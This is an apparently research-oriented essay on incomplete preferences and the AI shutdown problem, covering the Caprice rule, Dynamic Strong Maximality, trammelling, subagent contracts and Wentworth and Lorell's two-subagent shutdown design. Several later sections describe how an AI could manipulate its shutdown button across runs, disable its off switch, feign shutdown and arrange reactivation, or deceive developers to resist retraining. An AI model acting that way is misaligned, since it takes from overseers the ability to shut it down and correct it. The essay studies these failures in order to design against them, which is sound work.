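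Thornley replied that the rule extends to uncertain trades if one treats the risky branch as a lottery. Suppose an accountant can leave her job for a career in music. If she leaves, there is a 50% chance that somebody will later offer her an accounting job with slightly better pay. She predicts that she would accept that offer with probability *p*. Leaving is then a lottery with probability *p*/2 of the better-paid job and 1 − *p*/2 of a career in music. She compares this lottery with her present job and chooses whichever she prefers. If she has a preferential gap between them, she can leave or stay.

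The same method works for a tree of any size, because the agent can predict its choice at each later point and work backwards. Its predictions may be wrong, but Thornley argued, as he had about shortsighted committees, that a loss the agent doesn't know about can't push it to complete its preferences.

How the accountant weighs the things she cares about determines whether she has a gap between the lottery and her job. In one of Thornley's examples, someone cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. The weight on love may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on money. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at both ends of this range.

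| Option | Love | Money | Score with 0.4 on love | Score with 0.6 on love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Better-paid accounting | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Music | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Lottery: 0.1 better-paid accounting, 0.9 music | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

The lottery in the last row is the one she faces if *p* is 0.2. Accounting scores higher than the lottery at one end of the range and lower at the other, so the gap remains. (Thornley's comment gives the lottery's money score as 0.11 instead of 1.1, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

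With an even chance of the second offer, the gap remains whatever she plans to do. Even if she is certain to accept the better-paid job, the lottery scores 5.3 and 5.2, against 6 and 4 for staying. If the chance of the second offer were above 10/13, or about 77%, leaving and then accepting would score higher than staying at both ends, and the Caprice rule would require it. So the rule can apply even when future trades are uncertain, and it restricts the agent more as a good trade becomes more likely.

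### Dominance when some outcomes are unranked

One commenter thought that the accountant who stays still passes up a free gain. Suppose she would accept the second offer. If it comes, leaving gets her a better-paid version of her current job. If it doesn't come, she ends up in music, which she doesn't rank below accounting. So leaving never gets her a job she likes less than her current one, and half the time it gets her one she likes more.

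Thornley answered by distinguishing two relations between lotteries. One lottery statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good however chance turns out, and better in some case. Thornley expects advanced agents to avoid dominated lotteries. The commenter's argument relied on a weaker relation, which he called statewise pseudodominance, that also holds when some of the first lottery's outcomes are merely unranked against the second's. Leaving pseudodominates staying but doesn't dominate it, because if no second offer comes, the accountant has 10 fewer points of money than if she had stayed, so staying is better in a respect she cares about.

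A principle that told agents always to prefer the pseudodominating lottery would also give them cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson show this with three gambles that depend on the same chance event. In the pizza example, John and David roll a die to decide what they get.

| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | pepperoni | anchovy | mushroom |
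| Second | mushroom | pepperoni | anchovy |
| Third | anchovy | mushroom | pepperoni |

The first gamble gives a better pizza than the second on a roll of 1 or 2, and otherwise the two pizzas are unranked, so the first beats the second. Likewise, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. A single roll settles all three gambles, so this cycle does not depend on changing the chance event between comparisons, which the commenter had suspected was the only reason a cycle of Thornley's worked. The gambles also give the same chances of the same pizzas, so there is little reason to prefer any of them. An agent that followed the principle would pay to go round the cycle, which is the kind of waste the principle was supposed to prevent.

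An agent with preferential gaps still faces some constraints on its preferences between lotteries. Suppose somebody has a gap between being a lawyer and being a poet, and an extra dollar of salary doesn't close it. One gamble makes her a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other makes her a poet with an extra dollar on heads and a lawyer with an extra dollar on tails. This is an opaque sweetening case, like the pizza contract, so Francis and Gustafsson hold that she must prefer the second gamble. It gives her the same chance of each career as the first and pays a dollar more.

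Francis and Gustafsson support this verdict with a second argument. Someone choosing between a gamble that gives an apple on heads and poison on tails, and one that gives the reverse, shouldn't care which she gets. The same goes for an orange and poison. They assume that preferences are transitive and that a comparison of two gambles can ignore any state in which both give the same outcome. It follows that she shouldn't care which side of the coin brings the apple and which brings the orange, even if she can't compare the two fruits. If the same holds for careers, she shouldn't care whether the lawyer-poet gamble is reversed, and the other gamble gives a dollar more than the reversed one on both sides of the coin.

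This doesn't count against the accountant. Staying guarantees her something at least as good as her present job, while leaving gives her at most an even chance of that. Only one of the disputed principles, the one that leads to cycles, implies that she should leave.

A committee of expected utility maximizers gives Francis and Gustafsson's verdict in the lawyer-poet case, because each member gains from the extra dollar or at least doesn't lose. But their formal principle is broader than the case needs. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first is at least as likely to give something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The agent must therefore prefer a toss between sausage and cheese to a toss between pepperoni and anchovy. Each toss has an even chance of something at least as good as pepperoni, and an even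 chance of something at least as good as anchovy, but only the first can give sausage. However, John's expected utility is 2 from either toss, while David's is 2 from sausage or cheese and 2.5 from pepperoni or anchovy, so the committee prefers the toss between pepperoni and anchovy.

A gamble can also be worse than a sure thing without any of its outcomes being worse. In another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples, one job offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might have no preference between the first job and either outcome of the gamble, and still prefer the job to the gamble, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. A ranking of final outcomes therefore doesn't settle which gambles an agent prefers, so an agent that plans under uncertainty has to compare expected utilities,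 as Thornley's accountant does.

### Strong maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turned the idea of choosing among plans into theorems. Its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, extends a rule for single choices that the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had proposed. (He is not the Bradley who wrote *Pick the sugar*.)

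Richard Bradley thinks an agent whose preferences are incomplete may reasonably have preferences that aren't transitive. In his example, a teacher has only rough marks for three students.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject when their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and level in English. Bob and Carol tie because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to put Ann above Carol, but Bradley doesn't think she has to.

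If the teacher can give one prize, maximality allows Ann or Carol, since nobody ranks above either. But Carol ties with Bob, whom the teacher can't choose. Bradley's strong maximality removes any option ranked below another, then any option that ties with one already removed, and repeats this until it can remove no more, which leaves only Ann.

Bradley proved that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. Preferences also have a completion exactly when they meet this condition. When preferences are transitive, as those of John and David's committee are, strong maximality allows the same choices as ordinary maximality. Using strong maximality lets the later theorems cover agents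 like the teacher.

### What Petersen proved

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies the rule to plans and adds a memory. At each point, the agent keeps the strongly maximal plans among those still open to it, then drops any that was less choiceworthy earlier than another that remains. In single souring, suppose John and David have already taken the anchovy. Keeping it and swapping it for mushroom are both strongly maximal now. But at the start, they preferred keeping the pepperoni to the plan that ended with mushroom, while no plan was preferred to the one that ended with anchovy. So they keep the anchovy. The agent uses the memory only to choose between plans when it has no present preference between them.

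Petersen distinguishes two ways an agent can fail. Its preferences may force it into a sure loss, or they may merely permit it to take a loss or miss a gain. An agent that avoids both kinds of failure is invulnerable. His results depend on how the agent plans.

| How the agent plans | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One trade at a time | Strong maximality | No sequence of known offers can force it into a loss |
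| It picks a plan afresh at every step | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Invulnerable with known offers, and with uncertain ones if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| It reasons backwards from the end | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Invulnerable with known or uncertain offers, without that restriction |
| It picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | Any rule that picks an undominated plan | Invulnerable by construction |

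The restriction in the second row excludes puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's later choice and arranges the offers accordingly. It applies equally to agents with complete preferences. An agent that reasons backward with plain strong maximality can still miss gains because it compares only the options at each point, a problem the memory fixes.

The theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it has exact probabilities for uncertain events. An agent that follows the rule never carries out a plan when it prefers another available one. But the theorems take its preferences over lotteries as given, so they don't determine whether it should prefer the lottery that leads through music over staying in accounting.

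These results contradict Wentworth and Lorell's slogan that only utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies. When a reader asked how both could be right, Petersen replied that the slogan holds only for agents that judge each trade on its own, as Wentworth and Lorell had assumed. Their proof starts from a committee that sometimes misses gains, but an agent that plans well misses none by the standard of its own preferences.

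Dynamic Strong Maximality can't protect an agent from offers it has never considered. Like Thornley, Petersen attributes the resulting losses to the agent's ignorance rather than to gaps in its preferences. In single sweetening, a diner with complete preferences who was indifferent between mushroom and anchovy could also keep the mushroom and miss out on the pepperoni.

### Trammelling

If an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, its past choices limit its later ones. As choices accumulate, they might rule out so many options that the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. This worry is called trammelling, and it matters to anyone who wants the gaps in the agent's preferences to last.

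Petersen argues that when an agent knows all the offers from the start, it may pick any of several plans and follow that plan to the end without its preferences changing. He imagines a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it could have gone to the water and may do so next time.

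Petersen accepts, however, that unexpected offers can cause trammelling. Suppose John and David choose between pepperoni and anchovy, believing there are no other options, and take the anchovy. The waiter then offers mushroom. If they take into account the pepperoni they gave up, they have to refuse the mushroom every time, although they have no preference between it and anchovy. If they had known about all three pizzas from the start, Petersen would attribute the same refusal to their preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

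Two of his theorems limit how far this can go. If the unexpected branches lead only to outcomes that were already available to the agent, it can still choose freely among the options allowed at the start. If they lead to new outcomes, it can still choose freely between any unranked options, provided it prefers no other option to them, whether or not that option is available.

Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. The second theorem then guarantees that the best option in each class is never trammelled by the others. If the only pizzas are mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another. John and David always remain free to choose between pepperoni and anchovy, and only mushroom is ruled out.

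The full pizza menu doesn't divide this way. Sausage is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, which aren't comparable with each other. Sausage is the only pizza with none preferred to it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a free choice between different pizzas. Petersen's bound is therefore useful for some kinds of preference gaps but trivial for others. It suits the agents Thornley wants to train, which would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. If such an agent can compare any two courses of events of the same length, each length forms a class, and the best of one length is unranked against the best of another.

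### Wentworth's reply

A couple of months later, Wentworth replied that Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the rule moves all the trammelling to the first step instead of preventing it, even if nobody can predict which plan the agent will pick. If an agent's preferences slowly became complete over many choices, we would call that trammelling even if we couldn't foresee which complete ranking would result.

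The shutdown problem shows why this would matter. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between outcomes in which somebody presses its shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody does. On Wentworth's reading, the agent settles on a plan for one kind of outcome when it is switched on. It then either makes sure the button is pressed, or makes sure it isn't and stops its operators from changing that.

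Petersen agreed that his rule was not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. He cares which plans are allowed at the start because this shows which options the agent is indifferent between or can't compare, and so whether it minds shifting probability from one plan to another. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions on how the agent chooses, meant to stop it from interfering with the shutdown button.

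The two then found a formulation they could both use. Designers want an agent that won't spend resources to cause or prevent the button press, but will spend them to do better given that somebody presses the button, and to do better given that nobody does. No agent with complete preferences behaves this way across enough different outcomes, so the behaviour would reveal a gap in the agent's preferences. Wentworth now asked whether capable agents that follow Petersen's rule would keep showing this gap. Petersen thought his results were grounds for optimism, but he had not yet analysed an agent that follows both his rule and Thornley's conditions.

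Another commenter raised a more specific difficulty. In single sweetening, the rule makes John and David give up mushroom for anchovy, although they have no preference between the two, because keeping the mushroom would forgo the pepperoni. In the same way, an agent might let itself be shut down to escape detection after arranging for something to switch it back on in better circumstances. Petersen answered that the rule still allows the agent to end on either side of the gap. That is true, but the difficulty remains because a gap between final outcomes doesn't make an agent passive about the steps on the way, and its plan can include being shut down and switched on again.

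### What still separates the agent from a utility maximizer

The commenter who had argued with Thornley about lotteries later decided that the Caprice rule amounts to picking one of the best policies at the start and sticking to it. That makes the agent immune to money pumps, but he thought it also makes the agent behave just like a utility maximizer. Thornley disagreed, giving the example of an agent that trades *A* for *B*, trades *B* back for *A*, and then declines to trade *A* for an improved *B*.

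If one looks at a single run of choices, the commenter is right. A maximizer that likes *A* best could make all three choices, since nothing stops it from taking a free detour. The difference appears when the agent faces the same choices many times. An example that Petersen gave in reply to a similar challenge works for two dinners. On Monday, John and David choose between mushroom and anchovy with a free drink. On Tuesday, they choose between pepperoni and anchovy without a drink. Suppose that they care what they eat and drink, but not on which night. They have four plans:

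| Monday | Tuesday | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom | pepperoni | yes |
| anchovy with a drink | pepperoni | yes |
| anchovy with a drink | anchovy | yes |
| mushroom | anchovy | no |

The last plan is worse than the second, which replaces the mushroom with pepperoni and adds a drink. A committee that chooses freely will follow each of the other three plans some of the time. A utility maximizer would do so only if it were indifferent between them, which would require it to value mushroom the same as anchovy with a drink, and pepperoni the same as plain anchovy. Since the drink makes anchovy better, the maximizer would have to prefer mushroom to pepperoni, but the committee has no such preference.

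This test works only if the agent's choices among the allowed plans vary. The Caprice rule also allows an agent to settle every gap the same way, for example by always following David's tastes. Such an agent would behave like a utility maximizer no matter how often we observed it.

The same freedom affects what the agent will pay for. An agent with a gap between pepperoni and anchovy can refuse to pay a penny to swap either for the other. Unlike a maximizer, it can keep refusing both swaps after one of the pizzas improves by far more than a penny. The Caprice rule allows this refusal but doesn't require it. If the only way to get anchovy is to pay a penny, keeping the pepperoni is not better than paying, so an agent that chooses at random will sometimes pay. The veto rule would always stop it from paying, but would also make it miss the pepperoni in single sweetening.

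The shutdown problem calls for an agent that never gives up resources to change when it is shut down, so a further condition is needed to rule this out. Thornley's 2025 paper derives one from preferences that hold only between outcomes of the same length, together with other assumptions. The resulting agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, so it has no reason to give up resources only to change those probabilities.

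## 2023 to 2026: obstacles to contracts between subagents

Wentworth and Lorell argued that a committee with strongly incomplete preferences usually has something to gain from a contract. Whether it signs one also depends on what its members believe, what they know about each other and what they must give up to sign. An older theorem describes the committee that would result without these obstacles.

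### Harsanyi's benchmark

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group choosing among lotteries, where the group and each of its members rank lotteries by the expected value of their own utility functions. If the group weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

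Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. A group is dividing fruit between Ann and Bob, who both like coconuts least. It compares two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

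Either toss gives Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so neither cares which one the group chooses, and the group must be indifferent too. If it assigns 0 to a pair of coconuts, its utility for apple and strawberry must equal its utility for apple and coconut plus its utility for coconut and strawberry. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut differs from a pair of coconuts only for Ann, so the group must value it in proportion to her utility. Likewise, it must value giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry in proportion to Bob's utility.

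Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that a committee will complete its preferences, because it assumes the group's preferences are complete. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops that assumption and shows that, under a mild technical condition, the group's preferences correspond to a set of weighted sums of the members' utilities. The group prefers one lottery to another when every sum in the set is higher for the first. The veto committee is the extreme case in which the set includes all possible weights.

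Committees that have only partly agreed on a rate of exchange fall between these extremes. Suppose John and David agree to count David's utilities for between two-thirds and one and a half times as much as John's. This is enough to rank anchovy above mushroom and pepperoni above anchovy, so gaps remain only between lotteries, not between toppings. For example, a one-in-four chance of sausage, with anchovy otherwise, is worth 1.25 more to David than pepperoni and 1.25 less to John, so the committee has no preference between the lottery and pepperoni. A contract can therefore close the gaps that matter to the two men without making them an expected utility maximizer.

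Completion is harder if the members have incomplete preferences themselves, as they would if each were a committee. Danan proved that any general rule that then gives the group complete preferences satisfying independence must make it indifferent between everything, if the rule also respects unanimous indifference and ranks two options using only the members' utilities for those two. A particular committee could still pick one utility function for each member and add them up, but it would need some basis for picking them.

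### Members who expect different offers

*Why Not Subagents?* assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about which offers will come. Suppose instead that they disagree about which of two sequences the waiter will bring. If it is mushroom and then anchovy, John loses 1 from the contract and David gains 2. If it is anchovy and then pepperoni, David loses 1 and John gains 2. John thinks the first sequence has an 80% chance, and David thinks it has a 20% chance. Each therefore expects to be the one who gives way, and expects to lose 0.4 by signing.

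Drawing lots doesn't help here. John gains only if David waives his veto more than twice as often as John does, and David needs the same of John, so no pair of probabilities benefits both.

Wentworth and Lorell suggested that bets or insurance might save the deal, and in this case they do. Suppose a pound is worth 1 to each man, and whoever gives way gets a pound from the other. If mushroom comes first, John breaks even, and if anchovy comes first he gains 1, so he expects to gain 0.2. David expects the same. Different beliefs can also make a contract more attractive. If John and David swapped beliefs, each would expect the other to give way and would expect to gain 1.4 without any side payment.

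Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out which policies are efficient when the people they serve have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would like the robot to give the whole cake to whoever guessed correctly, because each then expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

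A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, it always gives that person the whole cake. If the weights are closer together, it always splits the cake. At exactly two to one, it may do either, but the person with the lower weight never gets more than half.

Critch and Russell proved that an efficient policy instead chooses the action that maximizes

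*w*₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[*U*₂].

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, and P₁(observations) is the probability that Alice's beliefs assigned to what the robot has since seen, given its actions. E₁[*U*₁] is Alice's expected utility under her updated beliefs, and Bob's terms are defined the same way. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If they disagree in the same way about a second cake and it is also red, her weight becomes 81 times his.

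To see why, suppose an agent is unsure whether it lives in the world Alice describes, where only her utility counts, or the world Bob describes, where only his does. Its expected utility is the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob each expect given their own beliefs, so its best policies are the efficient ones. As it makes observations, it becomes more confident that it lives in the world described by whoever predicted them better.

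Harsanyi's fixed weights apply when both members have the same beliefs. When their beliefs differ, a committee with an efficient contract still acts as a single maximizer, but an observer would see changes over time in how it trades off John's tastes against David's. Bets between subagents also matter for a shutdown design from early 2024, because its two subagents might bet on whether somebody will press the button.

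Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also caution that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract once they know who won the bet, but Bob would rather not after seeing a red cake.

### Choices that nobody can undo

One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post thought that contracts would fail where trades are irreversible. In the reader's example, John prefers freedom to prison and prison to death, and David prefers life to death. If David is dead, the committee prefers John free to John in prison, but it has no preference between either of these outcomes and one in which John is dead and David is alive. This is the same pattern as mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. The corresponding contract would sometimes trade John's life for David's, and sometimes David's for John's. Each trade would require raising the dead, because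 it starts from an outcome in which the person it would save is already dead.

Another reader replied that such trades have zero probability of being offered, so the committee never refuses anything that a utility maximizer would accept, and a utility function can describe its behaviour. Wentworth agreed that his argument might fail here. A weaker version still holds, in which the committee can add a preference about a trade that will never happen but gains nothing by doing so.

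Irreversibility by itself is less of an obstacle than the example suggests. Suppose two selfish climbers might each have a chance to save the other's life by sacrificing a finger. Either would refuse when the moment came, but before the climb, if they were equally likely to need help, both would gladly promise it. The promise can benefit both without either rescue being undone, because the two rescues happen in different possible futures. Similarly, one commenter suggested trading promises that come due tomorrow instead of outcomes that are already final.

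The first reader then imagined John and David slowly dying on a desert island, where a boat with room for only one might come. The reader expected bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other. Both would prefer drawing lots for the place to dying on the island, but the main obstacle is enforcement. The loser has no reason to accept the result, because no penalty could be worse than staying behind.

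### Private information and the cost of contracts

Subagents may also hide what they want. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can prevent some worthwhile trades between a buyer and a seller. Suppose each knows only their own value for the item, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. Then no bargaining procedure that both would join voluntarily can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider subsidizes it.

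For example, suppose John and David have an anchovy pizza and the waiter offers to swap it for pepperoni. John may pay David to drop his veto. The swap is worth either £2 or £6 to John and costs David either £1 or £5. Each man's two possible amounts are equally likely, and each knows only his own actual amount. John gains more than David loses unless the swap is worth £2 to John and costs David £5.

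If the swap is worth £6 to John, he can pretend that it is worth £2. He then gets pepperoni half the time, on terms that a man who valued it at £2 would accept, so he gains at least £4 half the time, or £2 on average. The procedure must therefore give him at least £2 on average for telling the truth, or he would do better to lie. By the same reasoning, it must give David at least £2 on average when the swap costs him only £1. The swap is worth £6 to John half the time and costs David £1 half the time, so together they must receive at least £2 on average. But the swaps create only £1.75 on average, so the procedure would need a subsidy of at least 25p.

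The theorem rules out perfect contracts, but useful ones remain possible. If John and David fix the price at £1.50 in advance and swap only when both agree, they secure £1.50 of the £1.75. Wentworth and Lorell's randomized contract is less exposed to the problem because both men gain from it however strongly they feel. They only need to know each other's rankings and the likely offers.

Some gaps may remain if whoever drafts the contract is unsure about the members' tastes. Danan and colleagues point out that a person's complete preferences may look incomplete to someone who has only partly identified them. A cautious drafter would include only the exchanges that help both men on every plausible account of their tastes.

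The commenter who raised Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem considered getting round it with a contract that reveals private information only under agreed conditions, but thought such contracts would be expensive to make. Even a simple contract may cost more than it is worth. In the example with two random offers, each man gains 1/9 from waiving his veto, so he won't sign if drafting and enforcing the contract costs him more than that. The gain is also smaller when the relevant offers are rare. Committees with costly contracts would therefore tend to fill only the gaps that come up often or matter a lot.

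Another reader asked what happens if subagents care about the bargaining itself. John might resent drawing lots to decide when he may use his veto. If he minds by more than 1/9, he won't sign, even if the contract costs nothing to draft. One can restate the argument by counting pepperoni obtained by lot as a different option from pepperoni obtained by agreement. But the contract then changes which options the committee gets, and may no longer make both men better off. Better technology could make the contract cheaper to draft without changing how John feels about it.

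### Trust within the committee

*Crystal Healing* considered what happens if subagents can't bind themselves. Its example is an agent called Atticus, made up of two members with opposite preferences between two options. The options could be, for example, pepperoni pizza, which John prefers, and anchovy, which David prefers. The pair has an even chance of starting with pepperoni and being offered anchovy plus a dollar each, or starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni plus a dollar each. Suppose each man values his favourite pizza at 10, the other at 0 and a dollar at 1. The table gives John's expected utility, then David's.

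| | David keeps his veto | David waives his veto |
|---|---|---|
| John keeps his veto | 5, 5 | 10.5, 0.5 |
| John waives his veto | 0.5, 10.5 | 6, 6 |

Both subagents do better if both waive their vetoes, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without some further reason to cooperate, both will keep their vetoes.

*Crystal Healing* predicts that cooperation will be easier among members who are alike or have built up trust, for instance through therapy that gets a person's conflicting parts to talk to each other. It also cites results about computer programs that cooperate after reading each other's code and proving that the other will cooperate. Two people can't do this, but parts of one mind, or one person at different times, may come closer to it. If so, a committee inside a single agent could complete its preferences more easily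 than a market of strangers.

They also saw a pressure against filling gaps, because every new preference might complete a cycle and expose the agent to a money pump. For example, John and David's committee already prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If it carelessly filled its gaps by preferring mushroom to anchovy and anchovy to pepperoni, its preferences would form a cycle. An agent with limited computing power may have good reason to leave some gaps alone.

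*Crystal Healing* claims that an inexploitable agent with incomplete preferences generally misses sure gains. A commenter objected that this holds only for agents that decide by veto, and that Atticus could take both offers and the extra dollars if its preference gaps had another source. Someone replied that the committee model can represent such an agent too. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that something true of the model need not be true of everything it represents.

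The missed gains in this example come from the veto rule, as the commenter says. But the veto model isn't the only one that misses sure gains, because an agent that tosses a coin at every preference gap would refuse Atticus's first offer half the time.

Another commenter doubted that every refusal to trade is a missed gain. In the commenter's example, a powerful being offers a father half a cent to rewind time, so that he has different children whom he would have considered equally good before any were born. He refuses, and he would also refuse a pill that made him willing to accept, because accepting would wipe out people who now exist. Others replied that the veto model was never meant to cover such cases. Another possible reply is that the father has no gap in his preferences. Once his children exist, he prefers keeping them to replacing them, and this looks like a gap only if the description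 of his options leaves out that they already exist.

### Gaps that fill by drift

An agent's preferences might also become complete without any contract. Thornley conceded that an agent may be indifferent to having the gaps in its preferences filled. But its designers would still care, because an agent that had no preference about when it shuts down might resist being switched off if it came to prefer running longer.

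Thornley hoped to show that filling one gap in an agent's preferences leads to unwelcome choices elsewhere. This relied on an argument by Tim L. Williamson, which Thornley had read only in a short version and wasn't convinced by. The argument seems right about careless changes, like the one that created a cycle among the pizzas, but it is harder to see how it could apply to a proper completion, which keeps every existing preference.

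His other idea was to train the agent to value its current preferences by penalizing it, in many different environments, for modifying them. An agent trained this way might deceive its developers to stop them from retraining it. Thornley thought the gaps themselves would reduce this risk, but he said he wouldn't want to rely on the remedy.

An agent that doesn't care whether the gaps in its preferences are filled has no reason to use resources to fill them, so outside pressures such as training are likely to determine whether they are filled. One commenter argued that these pressures favour complete preferences. The commenter claimed that, given any capable agent with gaps, one can construct a similarly capable agent without them, which will often be simpler. Someone else cited Petersen's agents, which have gaps and avoid dominated plans. The commenter answered that anyone who can build such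 an agent can build one with complete preferences at least as easily, and that the agent with complete preferences doesn't need Petersen's rule to avoid dominated plans.

An agent that follows Petersen's rule must remember which plans it has passed up. But a maximizer needs a rate of exchange, and the veto rule doesn't. Which agent is simpler to describe therefore depends on the case, and the simpler one may not be easier for a neural network to learn.

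The training method is probably more important. Standard reinforcement learning gives every outcome a single numerical score and reinforces whatever scores higher. The scores form a complete ranking, so when training compares two outcomes with different scores, it pushes the agent to prefer the higher-scoring one. Gaps in the agent's preferences can survive where the scores are equal or where training never makes the comparison. Developers who want particular gaps would therefore have to design the scoring to protect them.

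These exchanges included no measurements of trained models, so the strength of the pressure in practice remained open. One test for a gap would be to give a model the same choice many times, then improve one of the options and repeat. Asking only once wouldn't reveal a gap, because the model will usually name one of the options. In Thornley's ice-cream example, a model would show a gap by almost always picking mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, but picking pistachio about half the time against either. Running this test at several stages of training would show whether the gaps were closing.

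## Early 2024: a shutdown design with two subagents that each hold a veto

A shutdown design that depends on gaps in an agent's preferences may not last if contracts or training can close those gaps. In January 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published a design that keeps the vetoes but lets the subagents sign any contract they like. A simpler idea had already come up in the comments on *Why Subagents?*.

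### A member that guards the off switch

A capable AI that maximizes a single utility function has reason to disable its off switch. A reader of *Why Subagents?* noticed that a committee whose members hold vetoes need not have a single utility function. The reader suggested that one member could veto every plan that keeps people from using the switch.

Wentworth answered that this member would itself be a utility maximizer, so somebody would still have to write a utility function that makes an agent leave the off switch alone, which is the original problem. Simple attempts go wrong. If the member loses a point whenever someone presses the switch and the AI keeps running, it will approve a plan that hides the switch so that nobody can press it. If it gains a point whenever the AI shuts down, it will favour plans that provoke people into pressing the switch. If it objects to any change in the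 chance of a press, it will veto nearly everything, since almost any action changes that chance a little.

### How a contract could use the button

Thornley's proposal has no such guard. It relies on the agent's preferential gaps between earlier and later shutdown. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (Wentworth, 2023) explains how a contract like the one in *Why Not Subagents?* could get around those gaps.

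Imagine 100 runs of an AI, half of which go well for its task and half badly. The operators press the button in ten runs of each kind, so the AI finishes 40 good runs and 40 bad ones. It prefers finishing a good run to finishing a bad one, but has no preference between finishing a run and shutting down early. It can commit in advance to causing a press in ten more bad runs and preventing the press in the ten good ones. The AI still shuts down early in 20 runs, but it now finishes 50 good runs and 30 bad ones. This is an improvement by the AI's own incomplete preferences, and the AI achieves it by manipulating the button.

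A reader asked why this matters if the overall chance of a press stays the same. The answer was that the operators want to choose when to press, and the runs that go well by the AI's measure may be the ones they want to stop. Wentworth suspected that causation was what mattered, and that the agent should not cause switches between pressed and unpressed outcomes even when the overall frequency of each stays the same.

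Thornley replied that his agent would also obey a condition he calls timestep dominance. One option timestep-dominates another if it gives at least as much expected utility conditional on shutdown at each possible moment, and more at some moment. Suppose an agent that leaves the button alone gets 1 in the first period and, if it is still running, 2 in the second. If it blocks the button, it gives up the 1 but makes a second period more likely. Given shutdown after one period, leaving the button alone yields 1 and blocking it yields 0. Given shutdown after two, the totals are 3 and 2. The agent therefore prefers to leave the button alone. Contracts fill gaps in the agent's preferences, so Thornley did not expect them to overturn a preference it already has.

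That is a good reply when interfering leaves the agent worse off at every possible shutdown time, but it is less clear that it covers the 100 runs. Given that the AI finishes, its chance of having had a good run rises from one half to five-eighths, so interfering looks like a gain by that measure. The problem is that this measure reflects what a finished run is evidence of, when it should reflect what the AI's actions cause.

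### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), the agent acts in two steps. It first chooses an action, which could even be building other AI agents. Somebody then presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent sees the state of the button and acts again. Wentworth and Lorell want the agent to respond to the button without manipulating it, and they want the same of any agents it builds and any that those agents build.

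They assume that designers already have two utility functions, *u*₁ for the task and *u*₂ for shutting down. Nobody knows how to write either for a real system, but Soares and colleagues had made the same assumption, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to get past the obstacles that they had found. The AI contains one subagent for each function. Both must agree on every action, and if either vetoes, the AI takes a default action instead. The subagents maximize the following:

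- The task subagent maximizes E[*u*₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximizes E[*u*₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

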